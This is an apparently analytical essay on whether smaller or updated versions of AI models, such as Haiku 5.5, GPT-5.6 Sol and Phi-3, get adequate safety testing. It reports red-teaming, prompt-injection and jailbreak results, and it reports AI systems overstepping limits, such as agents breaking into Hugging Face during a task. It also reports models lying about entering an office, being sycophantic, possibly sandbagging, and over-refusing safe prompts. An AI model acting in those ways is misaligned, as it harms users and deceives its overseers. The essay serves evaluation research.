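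Haiku also refuses harmful work about as often as the larger models. Anthropic gave each model 61 forbidden hacking requests, ten times each, while it worked as a coding agent. Haiku refused 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 85.2%, Opus 5.5 81.0% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. Haiku's lead over Opus is about 20 of 610 runs, which could come from just two requests that Haiku always refused and Opus never did. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Haiku refused 82.6%, Sonnet and Opus 79.5% each, and Mythos 87.5%. Refusal rates did not follow the models' order of capability in either test.

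Haiku is noticeably weaker than Opus 5.5 at resisting prompt injection. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes, an attacker who had 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Haiku's figure is an average across settings, and its rate was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% when it used software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products, so the rates for users of those products may be lower.

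According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), the model works especially well for live customer support and web browsing, and it costs about 75% less to run, on average, than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also recommends it as a subagent, a helper that does parts of a job for a larger model. Someone who can't fool Opus directly might be able to fool the Haiku helper whose results Opus reads. A cheap model will probably read more untrusted web pages than an expensive one, which is a reason to test it more for prompt injection even if it needs less testing in biology.

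Testing Haiku itself also showed weaknesses that its better overall scores would have hidden. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Haiku did worse than before in long conversations about weapons. Anthropic also found remaining problems in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advises developers to add their own safeguards. But on elections, Haiku responded appropriately throughout 99% of long test conversations without a system prompt, the best result of any recent model Anthropic tested.

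*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't carry over to real homes. Bringing the knife was a failure of care or understanding, while denying the entry was a failure of honesty, and I would not expect a test for one to reveal the other.

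### Sonnet 5.5, which is nearly as capable as Opus 5.5

The argument that a smaller model needs less testing is easiest to accept when the capability gap is wide, as it is between Haiku and Opus. Sonnet 5.5 is much closer to Opus 5.5. It scores 167.93 on the index Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests into one score, while Opus scores 169.12. Sonnet also scored close to Opus on three automated tests related to CB-1.

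Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the higher thresholds, that Sonnet is less capable on most tests, and that Sonnet therefore doesn't reach them either. This would be a good argument even if the two models were equally capable, provided the tests of Opus were sound. But Anthropic also gives Sonnet lighter biology safeguards than Opus 5.5. Sonnet has only the set Anthropic used for Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has a broader set that also restricts research that could be used for harm as well as good. That difference is justified only if Sonnet is clearly weaker than Opus 5.5 in the relevant biology, and the nearly equal index scores don't establish this.

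Anthropic's reason is that it estimates Sonnet to be no better than Opus 5, and much worse than Opus 5.5, at helping to develop new weapons. It also reports that Sonnet struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks. That could well be right, since a combined index can hide a large gap in one subject. But the summary mentions no expert red teaming of Sonnet, which was the evidence Anthropic relied on when it judged how well Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 could help with new weapons. If Anthropic's biologists had a few more days, testing Sonnet would be a better use of them than testing Haiku.

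Sonnet's honesty results also show why Anthropic couldn't have used Opus's results instead. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet on most of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. But Sonnet did better on a public test of whether a model will say something it believes is false when it is put under pressure. On factual questions in 41 subjects, scored by weighing right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet did better than Sonnet 5 but worse than the other Claude models in the comparison.

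#### How far outside testing goes

METR's work on Opus 5.5 is an example of the outside evaluation a larger model gets. METR (2026) had access for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR didn't try to check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

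Even for Opus, METR's testing covers one kind of risk over two working weeks. METR also tested Mythos 5.1, and Mowshowitz lists a METR report on Mythos 5.2 among the contents of that model's card. For Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic argues from their lower capability instead of using METR's testing. That argument is reasonable for the risk METR was testing, but it would be less reasonable for jailbreaks or prompt injection, where a smaller model can be the easier target.

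Anthropic has used outside testers for at least one of its smaller models. The company said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, but the model's card has sections on external red teaming and on a live bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic also judged the risk of Sonnet 5 acting in unintended ways to be very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

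### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and has since moved on to Grok 4.6, so its card is evidence of how xAI handled a smaller sibling a year ago. Grok 4 Fast was meant to reason nearly as well as Grok 4 at much lower cost, and users could also turn the reasoning off. xAI took a middle course between full testing and relying on the larger model's results.

xAI ran automated tests of Grok 4 Fast, with safeguards removed, on biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion. The model correctly answered 54.5% of the text-only questions on a test of practical virology and solved 30% of 40 hacking challenges. xAI concluded that its dangerous capabilities approach Grok 4's but remain below them. The model card doesn't list Grok 4's scores alongside the new ones, so a reader has to look them up in Grok 4's card to compare the two models. For autonomous hacking, radiological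 weapons and nuclear weapons, xAI states only that its assessments are unchanged from Grok 4. Keeping the larger model's assessments is cautious if the smaller model is in fact slightly weaker.

The tests of behaviour show that even a single model can need testing in more than one mode. On 1,000 questions that put pressure on a model to lie, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47% of the time with reasoning on and 63% with it off. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut these rates to 21% and 54%, respectively. Testing only with reasoning on would therefore have made the instruction look much more effective than it is with reasoning off.

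xAI contradicts itself on whether users got this remedy. In describing the test, it says that it implemented the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast. In reporting the results, it says that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception, and it recommends that developers add one. Elsewhere in the card, xAI describes how it trained "Grok 4 Code" to follow instructions, which suggests that somebody adapted the text from another model's card and missed a name. Reusing text is harmless in itself, and the scores are specific to Grok 4 Fast. But the contradiction leaves a developer unsure which of the two dishonesty rates applies to the product.

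### Phi-3, a small family that Microsoft attacked repeatedly

Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which it began to release in April 2024, had no large flagship whose results the smaller models could borrow. The three models, mini, small and medium, had 3.8, 7 and 14 billion weights, and mini could run on a smartphone. Microsoft put them through what it called a "break-fix" cycle:

1. The training team assembled examples of safe answers, partly from public datasets.
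2. It trained candidate models on them.
3. It ran benchmarks to choose which candidates to pass on.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, attacked those candidates.
5. The training team used the weaknesses it had learned about to prepare the next set of examples, and started again.

The red team imitated ordinary users who ask directly for harmful content, and attackers who use public jailbreaks, disguise requests in simple codes, or lead the model step by step from innocent questions to harmful ones. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, while people checked the scores and conducted the step-by-step conversations. The red team also ran the same attacks on comparable open models from Google, Mistral and Meta.

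After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. This figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. The red team's findings guided the training, so the models may have improved more on the weaknesses it found than on others. Microsoft also doesn't describe any tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons, though this was probably less of a concern for models of that size in 2024 than it would be now.

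The same cycle produced different behaviour at different sizes. On a public benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, Phi-3-mini refused 75.0% of the unsafe prompts, Phi-3-small 96.5% and Phi-3-medium 79.0%. They wrongly refused 23.2%, 26.4% and 12.4% of the safe prompts, respectively. If Microsoft had tested only medium, it would have got a fair idea of how often mini refuses unsafe prompts, but it would have missed that mini refuses nearly twice as many safe ones.

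Microsoft was more selective in testing its successor, Phi-3.5, which it announced in August 2024. It ran automatic benchmarks on both Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Phi-3.5-MoE. The red team then recruited fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch to attack the model by hand, with English as a baseline, but it describes this work only for Phi-3.5-MoE. In all four languages, that model resisted common jailbreaks but was vulnerable to role-play over several turns. Microsoft doesn't report whether Phi-3.5-mini had the same weakness, although the smaller model is better suited to a phone, where there may be no other safeguards.

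Haiku 5.5, from 2026, is a partial parallel to Phi-3, with the rounds of attack and retraining spread over generations of models. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, which had 200 tries at each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios, or 10,800 in total. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of the attacker's attempts worked on coding tasks and 19% on computer use. Against Haiku 5.5, fewer than one in 1,000 worked on either, about the same as for Anthropic's most advanced models. An attacker trained on older models may miss weaknesses that are new in Haiku 5.5, and the 24.4% rate on Gray Swan's other benchmark is a sign that some remain. The parallel is only partial because Anthropic's summary doesn't describe repeated rounds of attack and retraining on Haiku itself.

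### Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and the surveys

Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a website that turns developers' model cards into trading cards so readers can compare the models and look for gaps in the reporting. The first edition has 28 entries: nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two each from Google DeepMind, Mistral and Thinking Machines, one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and none from Amazon.

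Some entries are for smaller models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small. But the site doesn't sort entries by variant, and the number of entries can't be used to count cards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries but share a card, while Haiku 5.5 doesn't have its own entry in either form. GPT-5.6 Sol has an entry, but Terra and Luna don't. The only entries from the two Chinese developers are for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, so there are no smaller versions to compare. The lack of an entry doesn't show whether a smaller version exists or how it was tested.

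The Google entries show why a comparison between versions needs to account for release dates as well as sizes. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in September 2026, seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only Pro model on the site. A smaller model released that much later may have caught up with the larger one, in which case the larger model's old results are a poor guide to what the smaller one can do.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an older survey from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether developers had reported tests both before and after adding safeguards. It covered seven systems, including Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and two from Chinese developers, and found that OpenAI's o1 had the fullest reporting. Alibaba had published only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1. The survey mostly treats a whole family as one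 system, so it gives no count of how often the smaller models were tested. It does quote Meta as saying that it had not detected meaningful help to malicious actors from "Llama 3.1 405B", the largest model in that family. The statement doesn't mention the smaller ones.

#### What the length of a card can tell us

Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast is six pages long without the references. These figures measure how much a developer wrote rather than how much effort it put into testing. A short summary covers METR's ten days with Opus 5.5, whereas an automated benchmark that runs overnight can fill a page with scores. Developers can also copy a lot of text from one card to the next with almost no work.

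A missing table is just as hard to interpret. The developer may have skipped the test, kept the result private or published it somewhere else, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna's honeypot results. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't check the developer's conclusion without the result, which is a real drawback.

Specific statements about the testing are better evidence than the length of the card: how many people took part, how many attempts they made, how long they had, and which version they tested. Anthropic disclosed in one sentence that it tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities without human experts or participants, and why, which readers could not have reliably inferred from the card's length.

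## Is the version that was tested the version people use?

Even when a developer names the model it tested, users can't always tell whether they are using the same version, because one name often covers several. Developers sometimes test one snapshot and release a later one, or update a model after release without renaming it. Testers and users may choose different settings, and a hosting company can change the model before serving it.

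### Snapshots from before the release

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. It ran the tests that depended on people, which were red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, on an earlier "near-final" snapshot. It ran all its other tests on the released model.

Red teamers wrote prompts and saw unlabelled answers from GPT-4o, o1 and the o3-mini snapshot side by side. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. Other red teamers who rated the same conversations judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o 83.1% of the time, and split almost evenly between o3-mini and o1. Gray Swan also opened the snapshot to public jailbreaking on 4 January, 27 days before the release. Users' attacks on it succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% for attacks on o1.

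OpenAI decided that the risk ratings based on these tests still held for the released model because the base model was the same and the later changes were small post-training improvements. Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches a model to be helpful and when to refuse. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the model's knowledge, which comes mostly from base training, than for its refusals, which come from post-training and are largely what red teaming tests. The released model did match its predecessor, o1-mini, on automated jailbreak tests, which is some reassurance, but only against attacks that were already known.

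OpenAI was still testing snapshots in 2026. When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August, it tested cybersecurity capability on near-final versions of both. It justified this by saying that it had added no new training meant to advance those skills before the release. The argument is stronger here because it concerns capability, although training in ordinary programming can also make a model better at hacking. It is less clear why OpenAI needed to use near-final versions, since these tests are automatic and one is a set of just 63 hacking challenges. The results for simulated networks are labeled "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" and "GPT-5.6 Luna (August)", so anyone who reads only the table will assume that they belong to the released models.

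Anthropic dealt with the problem better for Mythos Preview, using automated tests to check that its earlier snapshot was comparable to the released model. Such tests can reveal a difference large enough that the human tests need repeating, though they can't guarantee that a human red team would find the same weaknesses in both versions.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI put the August versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, 28 days after it published the July card. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. A person could therefore use GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and Codex on the same day and be using two different models. The tests below come from the August card, where OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month.

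| Test | August Sol | August Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts, images, long simulated chats, health, factual errors | reported | reported |
| Stricter rules for users under 18 | reported | reported |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | reported | reported |
| Prompt injection | reported | conclusion but no score |
| Biology, High level (four tests) | reported | reported |
| Biology, Critical level (three tests) | reported on two, third not run | conclusion but no scores |
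| Hacking challenges, web flaws, simulated networks | reported for a near-final snapshot | reported for a near-final snapshot |
| VulnLMP and three other exploit tests | described, no result | described, no result |
| AI self-improvement | not run | not run |
| Trained refusals in biology and cybersecurity | reported | reported |

OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because Sol performed much like its July version on several general tests. It gives no separate reason for Luna. It also skipped one of the three Critical tests in biology, on how well variants of a harmless virus would package. OpenAI bases the rating on the majority of the three tests, and Sol had already fallen short on two, so the third could not have changed the rating. But the July version had come closest to the threshold on that third test, so Sol's result there would have been the most useful sign of whether it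 was getting nearer.

OpenAI gives no August result for VulnLMP, its main test for the Critical level in cybersecurity. It rated both August models below Critical because their measured capabilities resembled those of the July versions. Luna's August rating rests on two inferences, because OpenAI had judged July's Luna from Sol's result. Both are plausible. August's Luna failed five of 13 simulated network attacks despite having 16 attempts at each, and it fell below even the High threshold on a test of flaws in web applications.

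The prompt-injection table has no column for Luna, yet OpenAI concludes below it that both models perform on par with earlier ones. The missing score probably wouldn't have revealed much, since every model in the table scored at least 0.998 out of 1. A month later, OpenAI dropped the test from the Astra card because recent models had saturated it. More importantly, OpenAI gave neither model a score on a harder test, the stronger attacks through search and software tools that it described in August. July's Luna had scored 0.897 on that kind of attack.

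Where scores exist for both July and August, they differ little. Sol's share of safe replies to severe biology requests rose from 0.943 to 0.954, while Luna's fell from 0.946 to 0.937. For most of the ordinary safety tests, however, OpenAI compared the August models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they were replacing in ChatGPT. That is the right comparison for judging whether ChatGPT has improved, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know whether the July results apply to the August models.

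August Sol did worse than the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant on some tests. On difficult prompts, it scored 0.765 for gore, compared with 0.827 for the older model, and 0.914 for sexual content, compared with 0.970. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the older model. OpenAI treats all three differences as statistically significant. It still released the model, after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, and promised to investigate why the experiments and the simulated conversations gave different results.

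### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, but the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with poor ideas and encouraged people who were angry or acting on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI reported in early May that the update had done well on automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions. It suspected that the sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI committed to blocking releases over such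 problems even when the measurements looked good.

Repeating every fixed test on the new version would not have prevented this, because none of the tests that decided the release measured what had changed. The user trial was also a poor way to detect flattery, since the people giving their opinions were the ones being flattered. The online evidence on self-harm in August 2026 is better in this respect, because OpenAI looked for undesirable responses and not just for signs that users were happy. But such responses are rare in ordinary use, and a short experiment can miss an increase.

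Users can also receive an update before outsiders can read how it was tested. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on the update 24 days later. The addendum reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses, so the delay probably did little harm. The same delay would have mattered more for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began withdrawing within days.

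Frequent updates also make older models less reliable as points of comparison. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The reported gap between a new model and an old one may therefore differ from the gap between the scores in their launch cards.

### Reasoning effort

The same weights can also behave differently depending on how long the model reasons before it answers. The August update gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that controls how much effort Sol puts into a response. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product and its capability tests at the highest.

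Testing at the lowest setting gives the best idea of what the typical user will encounter, because most people use that setting. Tests of dangerous capabilities use maximum effort because they are meant to show how much help a determined person could get, and that person would turn the effort up. OpenAI calls the result at maximum effort an upper bound, but this can only mean the highest of the available settings. It also warns that its tests give a lower bound on what the models could do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

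This division leaves out the model's refusals at high effort, which matter most for the kind of user the capability tests are designed around. Extra reasoning might help a model recognise a disguised harmful request, but it might also help the model complete a harmful task once it has agreed to try. Grok 4 Fast was dishonest more often with reasoning off than on, which suggests that the setting can matter. OpenAI could easily settle the question by running the same set of harmful requests at the lowest and highest effort settings.

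### Versions that refuse less

OpenAI deliberately gives some customers a different version. Security researchers need to write attacks in order to test defences, and an ordinary model often refuses to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards around it. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, this model is built on Sol and trained to be better at specialised hacking tasks and to refuse less.

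Only the second tier involves new weights. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests OpenAI used to measure refusals, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and 2% for Sol with Daybreak Blue access. Removing the surrounding safeguards from Sol evidently left its trained refusals intact. OpenAI usually tests Sol without those safeguards, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a Blue customer gets, but Sol's refusal scores are nearly useless for a Red customer.

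OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August before publishing a system card for it, The Next Web reported, although it had already rated the model High in cybersecurity and below Critical. The model's customers were vetted, which reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. Agents in OpenAI's own test environments had done so in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while pursuing an assigned task.

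OpenAI drew on that incident to test the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the test, in which the model gets a difficult hacking assignment and is surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

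OpenAI must have done at least about 1,300 runs to get a rate of 0.07%, so the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber is very unlikely to be chance. The benefit of the instructions is harder to judge, because if OpenAI did only about 1,400 runs, 0.07% is a single violation, and the difference between one violation and none could easily be chance. The model may also behave worse in situations that look less like the test.

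OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating it gives Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on. According to Riley, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks, while the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. An early search of the Firefox browser found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, its developer, rated high in severity. OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes this to concern that malicious users could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. GPT-6 Cyber, a version for a few specialists, had an outside capability test, but OpenAI's September appendix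 describes no such test for Sol and Luna, the versions in the same family that anyone can use.

OpenAI also makes a series of models for biologists, called GPT-Rosalind. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) leaves out results on capabilities outside biology. OpenAI explains that it trained the model incrementally from GPT-5.5, that the two have comparable capabilities outside biology, and that both had the same safety training. The argument resembles the one for o3-mini's snapshot, but this additional training was meant to change what the model can do. The argument is plausible for hacking, because training on biology is unlikely to improve a model's hacking much. It is weaker for refusals, because training a model to help with more biology may change how readily it helps with other things.

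OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the next model, has eight biology tests as well as sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The biology tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, virology and more specialised tasks, such as predicting how a coronavirus enters cells. It is sensible to concentrate the testing on biology, since this version should differ most from the general model there.

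### Which model is the hosting company serving?

With open weights, the developer may have no control over which version people use. In the invented family, a hosting company could serve Q, the 4-bit copy, to a customer who pays for S. Q costs less to run, and its answers look much the same. If Q's refusals are weaker than S's, the safety results for S are misleading for that customer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to check. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the hosting service and to a trusted copy of the published weights. Single answers can't be compared directly, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. The tester instead compares the two collections of answers by computing

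*D*² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average similarity between two answers from the service, *B* the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, and *C* the average similarity between one answer from each. A simple measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and *D*² should be close to zero. The tester then works out how large *D*² could get by chance.

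With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the method typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 services (each combination of company and model counted as one), 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method would be expected to flag only one or two by chance.

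The finding means that these 11 services weren't faithfully reproducing Meta's model. They may not all have secretly compressed it, because differences in software or in how a service picks words can also change the answers. Different wording also doesn't prove a difference in safety. And since the method misses some altered models, some of the other 20 services may also have been serving altered versions.

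A hosting company that wants to avoid detection can quantize a model or send only some requests to a substitute. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone are limited in detecting such subtle changes. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many services don't reveal them. Secure hardware that certifies which software it is running could offer stronger proof if the hosting company agrees to use it.

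None of these methods can fully check a closed model such as F, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. They could still send F the same prompts every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. A sudden change would suggest that the developer had updated the model or its settings. But users would need the developer to give each version its own name, and use that name in both the product and the system card, to know which version the safety results apply to.

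## If the largest model passes, can the smaller ones be presumed safe?

Developers often judge the smaller versions of a model by the largest one's results, even when every version has its own name. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in cybersecurity, and Anthropic did it for Haiku 5.5 in biology. The EU's rules contain a similar presumption.

### The argument from lesser capability

A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation by staying below the danger threshold. Suppose the developer of the invented family has tested whether F could help someone build a biological weapon. It switched off F's refusals, gave F good tools and skilled users, and found that F still fell well short of the threshold. Suppose also that S is smaller and less able than F but has the same training data, training methods and tools. Then F would do at least as well as S at anything that contributes to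 a weapon, so S must fall short of the threshold too.

The argument doesn't require an estimate of S's capabilities, because F's result serves as an upper limit. It suits dangerous-capability evaluations because their tasks are hard, and a weaker model is more likely to fail them. It also saves the most when tests are expensive, since nobody has to recruit another 150 beginners for an eight-week laboratory trial of S.

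The weak point is the word "anything". Let *c*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) and *c*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) be the shares of attempts in which F and S succeed at a dangerous task *t*. The argument requires

*c*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) ≤ *c*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) for every dangerous task *t*,

whereas ordinary benchmarks show only that S is worse on average. If F succeeds at 40% of hacking tasks and 10% of biology tasks, and S at 15% and 20%, S is clearly the weaker model overall. With a biology threshold of 15%, however, F passes and S doesn't.

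### Do the premises hold?

The premise that smaller models are less capable holds up well when researchers remove the models' refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that larger models then answered dangerous questions more accurately. With refusals in place, dangerous capability looked roughly constant across sizes, because the larger models knew more but also refused more.

Testing F with its refusals on can therefore make its pass worthless as evidence about S. *Willing but Unable* (2026) compares three sizes of one family of coding models. On one set of requests, the model with 3 billion weights (3B) refused nothing, the 7B model refused 73% and the 14B model refused everything. The 14B model's score of zero reflects its refusals rather than its ability, so it gives a developer no evidence about what the 3B model, which attempted every request, can do.

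F's score must also reflect its best effort. According to OpenAI's (2025) system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, METR tested early versions of both. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but warned that the model's outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal it. If a larger model hid its ability, its score would set the upper limit too low for the whole family.

Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to check whether two models had the same data and training. Different training can give a smaller model a particular strength, and Haiku 5.5 beat two larger Claude models on part of an RNA test. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cards described above, no small model crossed a threshold that its larger version had stayed below. A wide gap between F and the threshold protects better against such surprises than an assurance that the training was the same.

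Even with the same tools, a user can make more attempts with a cheaper model for the same money. Suppose F succeeds in 5% of attempts and S in 1%, but S costs a tenth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with F, a user gets ten with S, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is breaking into a server but much harder when it is writing a laboratory protocol. For hacking at least, developers should compare the models at equal cost as well as attempt by attempt.

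#### Small models that overtake an older flagship

A larger model is sure to be more capable than a smaller one only if both belong to the same generation. METR estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. According to OpenAI, METR found the new models more capable than other public models, which at the time included o1, the previous flagship. A pass by o1 therefore could not have justified presuming o4-mini safe, though a pass by o3 plausibly could.

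Newer small models also outscore older, larger ones on general tests. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5 mini at 83.9 out of 100 for factual accuracy and the older flagship GPT-4o at 77.5. (Their results label the smaller model "GPT-5", and only an appendix identifies it as GPT-5 mini. Similarly, "Claude-4.5" is Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is Gemini 3 Flash, so theirs isn't a ranking of flagship models.) Among Google's open Gemma models, the small Gemma 4 E4B scored 70.7 on the same measure, against 58.3 for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the previous generation. These tests don't measure dangerous capability, but the results undermine any presumption based on a model's place in the range.

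An older flagship's pass can still be useful if the developer directly tests whether the flagship is more capable than the newer model. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol on four biology tests before relying on Sol's result.

### Why the argument fails for behaviour

A model needs skill to exceed a danger threshold, but often needs very little to comply with a harmful request. Being smaller can make a model more or less likely to comply, because it may be worse at recognising a disguised harmful request but also worse at understanding what the user wants. The developer may also have given it less safety training.

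The aiXamine project gives the broadest comparison of sizes. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models, grouped the tests into nine areas and scored each model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores better. In nearly all the tests, each model answered each prompt once, with randomness turned off. Fixed rules or other AI models graded the answers, and regrading with a second general-purpose judge gave almost the same scores. The table shows scores in four of the nine areas for Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. "Harmful requests" covers mostly undisguised requests and toxic text. A low score under "harmless requests" means the model refuses too many of them.

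| Model | Factual accuracy | Resisting jailbreaks | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 32.0 | 54.5 | 94.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 37.9 | 62.8 | 96.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 68.8 | 98.6 | 85.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.5 | 98.8 | 86.6 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 71.5 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33.2 | 53.5 | 93.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.9 | 49.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
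| Gemma 3 12B | 57.1 | 49.7 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.3 | 48.0 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.9 | 67.6 | 97.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.6 | 58.3 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 55.4 | 96.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1 | 47.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

Factual accuracy almost always rises with size, and the only drop is between two Llama models from different releases. Resistance to jailbreaks rises with size in Qwen, falls in Llama and barely changes in Gemma above 1B. A developer who tested only the largest model in each family would have badly overestimated the resistance of the 2B Qwen model and underestimated that of the 1B Llama model.

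From Qwen's 2B model to its 4B model, resistance to jailbreaks rises by 36 points, while the score on harmful requests drops by 11. That looks more like a difference in training or default settings than an effect of size. Deniz and colleagues conclude that overall scores flatten at around 4B, and that the developer's safety training matters more than size beyond that point. The flattening is clearer for Qwen, which gained 14.4 points overall from 0.8B to 4B and 2.9 from 4B to 27B, than for Gemma 3, which gained 4.3 points from 1B to 4B and 5.1 from 4B to 27B.

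#### Small models under attack

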